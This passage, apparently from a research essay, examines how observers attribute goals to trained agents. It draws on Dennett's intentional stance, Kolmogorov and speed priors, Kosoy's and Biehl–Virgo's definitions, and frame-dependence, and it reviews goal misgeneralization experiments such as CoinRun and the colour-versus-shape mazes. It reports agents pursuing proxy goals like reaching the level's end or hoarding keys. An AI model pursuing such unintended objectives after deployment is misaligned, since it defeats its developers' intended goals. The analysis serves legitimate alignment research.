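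A trained network's mistakes, like a person's, may not look like random noise. The CliffWorld scores dropped sharply when only one move in ten was random, so the choice of behaviour model can matter a lot.

Could an observer avoid choosing a behaviour model by measuring simplicity in some other way? Armstrong and Mindermann consider several suggestions:

- *Limit the complexity of only the reward, or only the planner.* A zero reward is as simple as possible, and so is a greedy planner, so some degenerate pairs pass either test.
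- *Require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex.* This rules out the three standard examples. But one can divide the situations into two groups, using a planner that ignores the reward in one group and a greedy planner in the other, and so spread the complexity in any proportion.
- *Count running time as well as length.* The planner that always returns $\pi$ runs about as fast as $\pi$ itself. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to evaluate the reward for every action. However, if it can read the reward's program, it can recognise $R_\pi$ and just run the policy inside.

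They also consider examining how the agent makes its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both algorithms produce the same action, but the first estimates her chances from the cards and the second from Bob's behaviour. Examining the algorithm helps to distinguish these goals only if the observer can tell what its variables stand for.

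These ambiguities are harmless when predicting the policy as it is, because every compatible pair gives the same predictions. They matter when someone intends to change the policy. Suppose an engineer makes the CoinRun agent better at achieving its objective. If the objective is to reach the end of the level, the agent will get there faster, but if the objective is to avoid the end and the agent has been acting against it, the agent will start moving away from the end.

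### The language behind a simplicity prior

The length of an objective's shortest description, called its Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the language of the description. Switching to another general-purpose programming language increases any length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in the new language can begin with a translator for the old one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this amount can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language that encodes the sensible planner and reward as the single character "0" and makes everything else extremely long, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it.

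How much the choice of language matters depends on whether the objectives make different predictions. One language might have built-in screen coordinates, so that "go as far right as possible" takes 10 bits but describing a coin takes 200. Another might have names for the objects in CoinRun, so that "get the coin" takes 10 bits and "reach the end wall" takes 30. These objectives predict the same moves on the training levels, so watching the policy there for longer doesn't change the odds. They stay at $2^{190}$ to one for going right in the first language and about a million to one for the coin in the second.

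Once the coin moves, the policy's behaviour can distinguish the two objectives. In the invented record of 10,000 moves used earlier, "reach the end" needed 9,775 fewer bits of corrections than "get the coin", or nearly one bit per move. Someone using the language that favours "get the coin" by 20 bits would switch to "reach the end" after about 20 moves.

### Universal priors and speed priors

The choice of prior also affects whether the observer sees the system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues used a small family of devices in their experiments, but they also discuss a universal prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference. It includes every computable device and gives each one a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the device's program in bits. Its main advantage is that if some program predicts the system correctly, the weighted mixture of all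 the devices predicts almost as well, with a total loss of at most $\ell$ bits.

As mentioned earlier, one of these programs is a general planner. It acts as an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds only the interpreter's length, $\ell_I$. This gives

$$M_{\text{dev}}(a_{1:T})\ge2^{-\ell_I}M_{\text{agt}}(a_{1:T}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{agent}\mid a_{1:T})\le\frac{1}{1+2^{-\ell_I}}.$$

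The odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^{\ell_I}$ to one, however long the observer watches. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, this limit is too high to matter in practice. But if the language has a ten-bit command for planning, the odds can't exceed about a thousand to one, even for a system that pursues its goal perfectly.

A similar limit applies in the other direction if the goals also include every computable reward. For any deterministic device, "do what this device does" is a goal whose description is only slightly longer than the device's, so the agent mixture can predict the system nearly as well as the device can. If both classes are broad enough, neither description can gain an overwhelming advantage, and the result depends on constants that the language determines.

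A *speed prior* sharpens the comparison by also penalising a program for its running time. In a common version, a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}/t$. This penalises a device that contains a planner for all the time it spends planning, which greatly weakens the interpreter bound. The agent mixture still has no penalty for planning time.

This is why Orseau and colleagues warned that everything may look like an agent. We can redescribe a deterministic device of length $\ell$ that needs $t$ steps as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does. If this adds 20 bits, the goal has a weight of $2^{-\ell-20}$, which is greater than the device's weight of $2^{-\ell}/t$ whenever $t$ is greater than $2^{20}$, or about a million steps. By this measure, any deterministic program that runs long enough is an agent.

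Orseau and colleagues suggest giving goals a lower prior weight, for example by doubling the length penalty from $2^{-\ell(R)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(R)}$. This penalises a 50-bit goal by another 50 bits, and a goal that contains a network of 20 million bits by another 20 million. It therefore penalises the redescribed devices severely, and short goals such as "win at go" much less. However, their theory does not require the factor to be two.

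### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a definition of goal-directedness that uses description length in another way. It compares the length of the goal with the length of the policies that would achieve as much. In outline, for a utility function $U$ and a description $B$ of what the agent believes about its environment,

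$$g_U(\pi)=\min_{\pi':\;\mathbb E_{\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]}\ell(\pi')\;-\;\ell(U)\;-\;\ell(B).$$

The minimum is over all policies that, according to those beliefs, do at least as well as $\pi$. A policy scores high for a goal if the goal and beliefs are simple but every policy that does at least as well is complicated.

This gives several of the degenerate goals low scores. If the reward is constant, every policy does equally well, even one as simple as "always press left", so the score is about zero or lower. For $R_\pi$, the policy $\pi$ does well enough and is at most a few bits longer than the reward that describes it, so the score is at most a few bits.

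The definition also distinguishes seeking a goal from avoiding it. If an agent always does as badly as possible at some goal, every other policy, including the simplest, does at least as well, so the definition doesn't credit the agent with having that goal. Kosoy's definition avoids the reversed planner problem because it treats success, not failure, as a sign of having a goal. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though not a very controversial one.

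The interpreter is a problem here too. If running time doesn't matter, a short program can often find the best policy by trying every possibility. For a computable environment with a limited number of steps, that program consists of the goal, the beliefs and a general planner. The program for some policy that does as well as $\pi$ is then longer than the goal and beliefs by at most the length of the planner, so $g_U(\pi)$ can't exceed that length. Winning at go, for example, would get a modest score, because exhaustive search would in theory play perfectly. A measure of complexity that includes running time avoids this problem, since exhaustive search at go would take far too long.

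Kosoy's definition can't determine the CoinRun agent's goal from the training levels alone. The same policies succeed at getting the coin and at reaching the end of those levels, so the two goals' scores differ only because of the goals' lengths, which again depend on the language used to describe them.

### From four goals to 400

In the ten-step example, raising the number of possible goals from four to 26 was enough to produce a tie between agent and device. More generally, if there are $N$ equally weighted goals, only one of them fits, and the device stays in one context for all $T$ steps, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give

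$$P(\text{agent})\approx\frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{(T+2)(T+3)+6N}.$$

With 400 possible goals instead of four, the probability falls from 0.87 to 0.06 because the observer has spread the same prior weight over a hundred times as many goals. The system itself has not changed. If it continues in the same way for 100 steps, the probability rises to about 0.81, and it takes 123 steps to return to 0.87.

The example can understate the probability that the system has a goal, because only one goal fits the behaviour. If the 400 goals were the squares of a 20-by-20 grid, a straight path could fit several squares further along the same line. If five squares fit, the probability that the system has a goal would be about 0.25 after ten steps. The observer would then be more confident that the system had a goal than about which goal it had.

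The recovery is slow because the system keeps doing the same thing in the same context, which a device soon learns to predict. If the goal instead had a prior weight of $2^{-50}$, as a 50-bit goal would under a simplicity prior, the agent description would need about 82 million steps in a single context to catch up with the device description. If every step took place in a new context, the device mixture could only give each action a probability of 1/4, and the agent description would be ahead after 28 steps. Varied situations therefore help the observer both to distinguish between goals and to overcome a prior that is unfavourable to goals in general.

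### Colour, shape and the green channel

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why the vocabulary for objectives matters. They trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested them in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem, so they seemed to have learned to seek a colour rather than a shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that shrinking the image to the size the agents saw made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, but their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

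They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and so seemed to care about colour, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line to the gem, and so seemed to care about shape instead.

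The explanation lies mostly in how the agents receive images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red numbers, the green numbers or both. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green numbers, so an agent that relies on the green numbers will go to the yellow gem, as if it preferred colour to shape. An agent that relies on the red numbers can detect both objects and may well choose the line.

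Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds and having them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour or shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

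In English, "go to the yellow thing" is shorter than "go to whatever has high values in the second colour channel". In a language based on the agents' input, the second description is shorter, because describing yellow requires two channels. An observer who considers only colours and shapes will attribute goals to the agents that predict their behaviour well in some tests and badly in others, and may never consider the goal that predicts it best.

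The experiment also shows a problem with using a simplicity prior to predict how a policy will behave in new situations. Nearly all these agents were good at finding the yellow line, so they behaved in much the same way on the training mazes. Given only that behaviour, a simplicity prior would assign them all the same goal, whichever language the observer used. But the agents made different choices in the test mazes. Of another 512 agents, trained to find a white line, only one was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. No prior over objectives could have identified that agent from its training behaviour. At best, the observer could have used a good prior to estimate how often such agents occur.

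## How the attributed goal depends on the observer

Two observers of the same policy can differ in their priors, their computing power, where they draw the line between the system and its surroundings, and what they want the prediction for. Each of these differences can change which objective best predicts the policy's behaviour, and therefore, under the predictive definition, what the policy's goal is.

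### Knowledge, computing power, boundaries and purposes

An observer's background knowledge includes the concepts they have as well as the prior. Dennett cites research showing that chess experts can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. Similarly, in the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, only an observer who knew about the colour channels would think of attributing a goal based on the green numbers.

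Computing power matters because an observer has to work out what a goal implies before using it to make predictions. Suppose two people watch a chess program that has 30 legal moves in each position (the figures here are invented). One can look only two moves ahead and rarely sees a forced win, so if the program's goal is to win, all 30 moves look equally good to this person. The other can search deeply and finds a single best move, which the program plays 80 per cent of the time. Both can also test the hypothesis that the program's goal is to capture pieces within two moves, which correctly predicts its move 40 per cent of the time. The table gives the average number of bits per move that each observer needs to correct the predictions.

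| Observer | "It wants to win" | "It wants to capture pieces" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looks two moves ahead | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Searches deeply | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The two observers have the same record and the same prior, but the weaker one should conclude that the program's goal is to capture pieces, and the stronger one that its goal is to win. A third observer, who can run the program, can predict every move exactly without attributing either goal to it.

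The observer also chooses the boundary of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person, who feels and acts with it, or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, an observer of a learning system could include every layer of its neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.

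Suppose the CoinRun network had two parts, one that estimates the coin's position and one that steers towards that estimate, and that the estimate was always the right-hand end of the level. An observer who counts both parts as the agent will find that "reach the end" predicts its behaviour best. An observer who counts only the steering part as the agent, and treats the other part as a bad sensor in its environment, will prefer "get to the coin's estimated position", because the steering part would head for the middle of the level if the estimate were there.

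Whether the observer counts the random number generator as part of the system can also matter, because a policy has to be deterministic to be the unique optimum in the theorem of McGregor and colleagues. A system that includes the generator acts at random, so it is not the unique optimum for any goal. Without the generator, the system deterministically calculates a list of probabilities as its output, and the theorem supplies a goal for which exactly this output is best.

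Finally, observers want predictions for different purposes. Dennett borrows an example from William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater just averages over an area full of ants. In the scoring template, an observer can express a purpose by giving each situation a weight $c(h)$ that reflects how much a mistake there would cost:

$$\sum_{t}c(h_t)\log P(a_t\mid h_t,R).$$

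Arghal and colleagues tested a language model that sometimes went out of its way for a useless key. "Reach the goal" is a good enough description of its objective for someone estimating how long its routes will be. Someone responsible for keeping it away from keys would give much more weight to its moves near a key, and would want an objective that assigns keys some value.

### Two interpreters of one person

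Some disagreements of this kind are only about how much detail to include. In "Real Patterns", Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his easier calculations let him make more bets. Dennett thinks the choice of pattern depends on how dangerous errors are and how many resources an observer has for detection and calculation.

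Dennett then gives Jones and Brown a harder case, a woman named Ella. Their interpretations agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but differ on particular points, so they sometimes make different predictions. For example, Brown may expect her to kill herself when Jones doesn't. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. If there is no pattern in who is right, neither can use his mistakes to improve his interpretation, and Dennett sees no ground for calling either interpretation closer to the truth. Even if Ella does kill herself, Jones can treat this as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

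Dennett contrasts this with a milder view he finds in Donald Davidson, who compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Readings on the two scales never conflict, whereas Jones and Brown make conflicting predictions about what Ella will do, and Dennett holds that both may still be describing real patterns. But he rejects an interpretation as wrong if its defender has to explain a failed prediction by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to invent a reason for that belief too.

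Suppose that Ella makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and Jones and Brown each predict all of them. They make the same prediction for 900 decisions, and 850 of those predictions are correct. They disagree on the other 100, where each is correct half the time. Each therefore predicts 900 decisions correctly and needs about 0.47 bits per decision to correct his errors.

Although the two interpretations tie, a third observer who uses both can predict Ella's decisions better than she could with either alone. The observer is 94 per cent confident when Jones and Brown agree and gives even odds when they don't, so she needs only 0.38 bits per decision. This saves about 90 bits over the whole record, so combining the interpretations shortens the total description if the second takes fewer than 90 extra bits to state. But the combined account no longer attributes a single set of goals to Ella, and it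 favours neither Jones nor Brown where they disagree.

Dennett's argument shows only that such a tie is possible. He accepts that in many cases one interpretation may eventually fit new evidence better.

### An observer who needs no goals

Dennett argued that even an observer with unlimited computing power would miss something if it did not attribute beliefs and desires to people. *True Believers* (1981) imagines Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone, which seems to threaten the reality of goals. But when a stockbroker orders shares, the Martians could predict the exact movements of his fingers and the exact sounds he makes, and still might not see that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

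Anyone who runs a copy of the CoinRun network is in much the same position. They can calculate every button press without noticing that the agent would have reached the end of the level from a different starting point, or with the enemies placed elsewhere.

This reply works against Martians who calculate only what actually happens. If they also calculated what would happen after many small changes, they would find the regularity and could describe it as wanting to buy shares. So any observer can find the pattern, though only some need it to predict behaviour.

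This is a problem for the word "best" in the predictive definition. The Martians can predict people better with physics than with any objective, so if a system has a goal only when an objective beats every other description, people have no goals relative to the Martians. Dennett agrees that predictions from physics trump those from the intentional stance, but adds that they usually take too much computation to be practical. So his realism is another reason for "best" to take account of effort as well as accuracy.

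### Interpretations that are consistent

The consistency test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, mentioned earlier as an alternative to comparing predictions, works as follows. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo start with a machine whose internal workings the observer knows. It has an internal state $m$, which determines its output $\omega(m)$, and each input $i$ moves it to a new state $m'$. The observer then attributes three things to the machine:

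- a model $\kappa$ of a world with hidden variables $h$, which says how the machine's actions affect them and what inputs they cause;
- a reward for each combination of hidden variables and action;
- an interpretation map $\psi$, which turns each internal state into a belief about the hidden variables.

The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief must change as Bayes' rule requires, and the machine must always do what is best given the belief and the reward. For any input that the attributed model counts as possible, the conditions are

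$$\psi(h'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_h\kappa(h',i\mid h,a)\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',i\mid h,a)\,\psi(h\mid m)},\qquad a=\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(\cdot\mid m)),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the attributed world and reward.

In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, and the observer reads it as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1. If the number is 0 and the input is 1, the machine's own rule changes the number to 0.25. In the attributed world, the variable then has an even chance of becoming 1, and the input 1 has a probability of 1/5 if it does and 3/5 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives

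$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6}=0.25,$$

so the machine's new state matches the belief it should have.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs attributed to a machine to be consistent, not correct, so the attributed world need not resemble the machine's real surroundings. Observers can therefore attribute different goals to the same machine. For example, a lamp might switch on whenever its sensor registers darkness. One observer can say that the lamp believes it is dark and wants to be on in the dark. Another can say that the lamp wants to be on in daylight and mistakes darkness for daylight because it believes its sensor works backwards. Both interpretations satisfy the two conditions and predict the same behaviour.

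The definition allows at least one interpretation of every deterministic machine. The observer can treat the machine as having beliefs about a world whose only hidden variable always matches the machine's state, and as being rewarded for whatever output it gives in that state. Its beliefs then update correctly and its output is always optimal. This is again the reward for "doing exactly what the policy does", with matching beliefs added.

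The conditions also exclude some sensible interpretations because they require exact Bayesian updating. A network that only roughly estimates where things are would not meet the conditions under the interpretation most people would give it, but would still meet them under the trivial one.

### Beliefs that change with the interpretation

McGregor and colleagues also ask how the beliefs an observer attributes to a system should change as the system acts, and find more than one answer.

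Suppose a system only needs to succeed once. On the first step, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which has happened. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring the first success in Y. The best choice is B, because in X the system has already succeeded.

An observer can explain this choice in two ways. The system may be certain it is in Y and be trying to succeed there, or it may believe it is probably in X and attach no value to succeeding again. McGregor and colleagues prove that the first explanation is always available for a system that acts optimally without limits on its thinking. They call its rule for updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", because the system updates as if it had not yet succeeded, whether or not it has. The second explanation uses ordinary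 Bayesian updating, but changes the attributed goal so that only the first success counts. So two observers who agree about every action can disagree about whether the system is 90 per cent sure it is in X or certain it is in Y.

In rational choice theory, descriptions of the same preferences usually differ only by a simple transformation, such as a change of scale. McGregor and colleagues say that the descriptions in their framework can be very different in character. More observation would not narrow them down, because their observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs.

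McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They say their results call into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour, even in principle. They point out that Orseau and colleagues could do this only by assuming well-defined classes of agents and devices at the start.

The two approaches are more compatible than this suggests, because Orseau and colleagues never claimed that their probability was independent of the observer. Once the observer limits the possible goals, the distinction returns, but it depends on those limits. McGregor and colleagues suspect that accounting for a system's limited memory and computation may give a better way to rank interpretations, though they have only begun to study this.

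### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent at all may also depend on the observer. They use a definition from the philosophy of biology, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A set of choices, called a *reference frame*, determines whether a system meets each condition.

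They argue that none of the conditions has a definite answer until someone makes such a choice:

- *Source of action.* A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its own movement, while a bird flapping its wings does. Methods for testing this use a causal model, and their results depend on which variables the model includes.
- *Goals.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude these, an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
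- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. In another sense it never does, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that someone has to choose. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and still lacks a formal proof. They also suggest selecting frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and a choice made that way would not be arbitrary.

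The comparison with physics is also limited, because nobody has a rule for converting the goal that one observer attributes to a policy into the goal that another would. By contrast, a passenger on a train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to the carriage, and anyone who knows how the train is moving relative to the platform can convert one speed into the other.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They base this partly on the difficulty, described earlier, of saying exactly which goal a mouse has when it goes to the cheese.

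They also consider systems that influence each other, such as two mice that can both smell a piece of cheese and see each other's moves. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing to mislead its rival, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To consider the bluff, an observer can't treat the rival as just part of the environment. The observer has to assume that the mice are competing and work out what each thinks the other will do, which quickly becomes too much to calculate. So the observer's computing power also limits which frames are usable.

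These are good reasons to state a model's assumptions along with its score, as Rajcic and Søgaard recommend, but weaker reasons to deny that the score is objective. Two people who give MacDermott and colleagues' method the same utility function, environment and policy will get the same number. The number describes a relation between a model and a system, and facts about relations can be objective.

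### Does more data make observers agree?

Although the attributed goal depends on many choices, Dennett argues that an observer can't attribute just any goal, because people who rely on bad interpretations lose bets. This test rules out many interpretations, but not the second interpretation of the lamp, which predicts as well as the first. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a stricter criterion, under which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of it. This rules out reading a game of chess into the positions of a falling stone, for example, because the program would need a long list matching each position to a move. The criterion doesn't settle the case of the lamp, because the program needs only a few extra instructions to reverse a sensor.

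Another reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that enough data will make observers agree. Their predictions, at least, will converge if each observer has a universal prior and the policy is deterministic. As mentioned earlier, the total number of bits an observer needs to correct their predictions then never exceeds the length of the policy's shortest description in their language. Because this total is bounded, the observer must eventually predict the policy's actions with near certainty. The same is true of an observer with a different language, so the two end up making almost the same predictions.

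It can take a long time before the guarantee limits an observer's errors. If a network's shortest description is 20 million bits, an observer could guess blindly among four actions for ten million moves and still satisfy the guarantee. In practice both observers would predict much better long before then, because they would find short descriptions, such as "reach the end", that are nearly right.

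A more serious limit is that the observers converge on predictions but not necessarily on a goal. Suppose one observer thinks "get the coin" is a thousand times as likely as "reach the end", and another thinks the reverse. Both will make the same forecasts on CoinRun's training levels, and those levels will never change either observer's odds.

The observers also converge only on the kind of data they keep receiving. When someone moves the coin for the first time, one observer is almost certain that the agent will go to the coin, and the other is almost certain that it will go to the end. Whoever is wrong needs about ten bits to correct the mistake, and after that they agree. The theorem allows this because it limits an observer's total error but not when the errors occur. The move they disagree about could be the first one after the system leaves testing, and the most important to predict.

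Convergence deals only with differences in the prior. No program can compute a universal prior exactly, so observers with limited computing power must use something else and may continue to prefer different goals, like the two who watched the chess program. Observers who draw the system's boundary in different places collect different data. Observers with different purposes may agree on every probability and still choose different summaries.

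Observers who disagree about an agent's goal can still agree on a test, such as moving the coin and seeing where the agent goes. Rajcic and Søgaard propose a similar test for AI systems in general, which is to watch them in realistic simulations, like those used to train pilots, and record how their behaviour changes with the circumstances. The method works only as far as the simulation resembles the situations that matter. Rajcic and Søgaard note that people keep finding new uses for AI systems, so a simulation based on present uses may leave out situations these systems face later.

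## Definitions of goal misgeneralization built on the intentional stance

When someone moves the coin and the agent doesn't collect it, the agent may have lost its skill and got stuck or run into an enemy, or it may have run skilfully to the wrong place. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues each published a definition of goal misgeneralization that tries to distinguish these two failures by behaviour. Both definitions draw on the intentional stance. Langosco and colleagues use the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues, while Shah and colleagues cite Dennett directly.

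### Low reward from a policy that looks like an agent

According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it meets two conditions in the test environment:

1. Its reward, measured by the intended objective, is low.
2. On average, the agent mixture gives its trajectories a higher probability than the device mixture does.

They don't specify what to average. A few short trajectories would dominate an average of raw probabilities, so the natural reading uses logarithms:

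$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\ln M_{\text{agt}}(\tau)-\ln M_{\text{dev}}(\tau)\big]>0.$$

A policy that gets low reward and fails the second condition has a capability failure. For a policy that meets that condition, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate behavioural objective.

The agent mixture requires a behaviour model, and Langosco and colleagues mention two besides the one they use. The popular choice makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The other is to train a network to maximise $R$ and measure how probable the trajectory is under the trained network. The observer would then rely on what training for $R$ produces instead of assuming how a rational system behaves, but Langosco and colleagues say this is intractable in practice.

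The definition has no threshold for "low" reward, which matters even in CoinRun. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude baseline that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. Shah and colleagues made a similar check by making the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed. Because the coin often lies in the path of an agent on its way to the end, it makes more sense to compare the reward with that of a policy that ignores the coin than with zero.

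A more serious gap is that neither condition requires the behavioural objective to differ from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues include this requirement in their informal description but not in the formal definition. For example, the triangle that took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away would have received no reward if the experimenters had ended the episode after 60 steps. The agent mixture would probably still have predicted its path better than the device mixture, so the definition would have classified this as goal misgeneralization, even though the triangle was heading for the right balloon and was just slow.

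The formal definition doesn't mention training either. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates it with the added requirement that the policy earned high reward in training, but leaves out the mixtures. In this version, the policy acts capably and "appears" to optimise something else, which the mixtures were meant to make precise.

### Testing the definition on scripted paths

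Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, with equal prior weight, plus whichever square held the reward. The devices again reacted only to the cell ahead. A script generated four kinds of path, each from a random starting square:

- *In-distribution.* The reward is at a fixed square, and the path is a shortest route to it.
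- *Goal misgeneralization.* The reward is at a random square, but the path is still a shortest route to the old one.
- *Capability failure.* The reward is at the fixed square, but the path is random for 50 steps. If it happens to meet the route from the old starting square, it follows that route to the reward. This imitates a policy that has memorised a single route.
- *Robust.* The reward is at a random square, and the path is a shortest route to it.

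The table gives the negative log-likelihoods (lower is better).

| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

All four classifications are as intended, but no trained network produced the paths. The experiment shows that the calculation can correctly classify behaviour that the researchers wrote to be goal-directed or aimless. It doesn't show that the CoinRun agent meets the definition, because nobody calculated the mixtures for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties with priors and computation mentioned earlier.

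The first two kinds of path follow the same rule, which is to take a shortest route to the fixed square, so the difference between their scores probably reflects the particular paths, such as how long they were. The mixtures can't distinguish a policy before the shift from the same policy after it, but the fall in reward can.

The capability failure is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Blind guessing among four moves for 50 steps would score $50\ln4\approx69.3$, so the device mixture does about as well as guessing and scores better than the agent mixture only because the agent mixture does worse. Real capability failures may be less random. Suppose a policy fails by always taking an efficient route to the same corner and getting stuck there. The goal of being in that corner would predict its path very well, so the definition could count the policy as goal-directed.

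### What the trained agents did

The evidence from trained networks comes from experiments in which Langosco and colleagues proposed an objective based on watching the agent. They say that showing a plausible objective is enough for their purposes.

After the CoinRun agent ignored the moved coin, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and larger shares helped more. In their replication, Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. An agent that had seen coins only in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

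For comparison, Langosco and colleagues also show a capability failure in CoinRun in the slides for their paper. They changed the contrast of the image the agent sees.

The other experiments used mazes. In one, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse still relied on the corner when training varied the cheese's position within a small region around it, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

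In another experiment, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying. Collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for the reward, but it had led to high reward while keys were scarce.

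In the maze experiment that Ramanauskas and Şimşek later investigated, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89 per cent of the time. This figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Newer experiments found the opposite preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, and trained some of them again on another object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had new colours or shapes. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour. One possible reason for the difference is that yellow appears in two of the image's colour channels, while red and blue each appear in one. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, though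 Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents differing only in their seed can have different preferences.

Brown and Young also tested whether the choices were coherent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score $v$ for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The predictions would have been much less accurate for an agent that chose erratically, or that preferred $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.

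Researchers can run this predictive test of goals on trained networks, unlike the full mixtures. But it compares preferences only with incoherence, not with a device. A simple rule such as "move towards whatever looks most like a cross" would also produce coherent scores.

Informal accounts often make the attributed goal sound more certain than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the CoinRun agent ignored the coin and went to the coin's original location, but Langosco and colleagues concluded from their test with a permeable wall that the agent was moving right.

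### Behaviour consistent with a goal

Shah and colleagues do without mixtures. They call a policy's behaviour *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the policy performs the corresponding task well there. They call a policy *capable* of a task if quick tuning, such as a little further training, would make it perform the task well. Tuning counts as quick by comparison with learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the test setting:

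1. The policy is capable of the intended task.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A policy can be consistent with several goals at once. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with at least two on the training levels, but it stops being consistent with one of them when the coin moves. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so they accept that a policy does not reveal a unique objective. They don't require the policy to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it.

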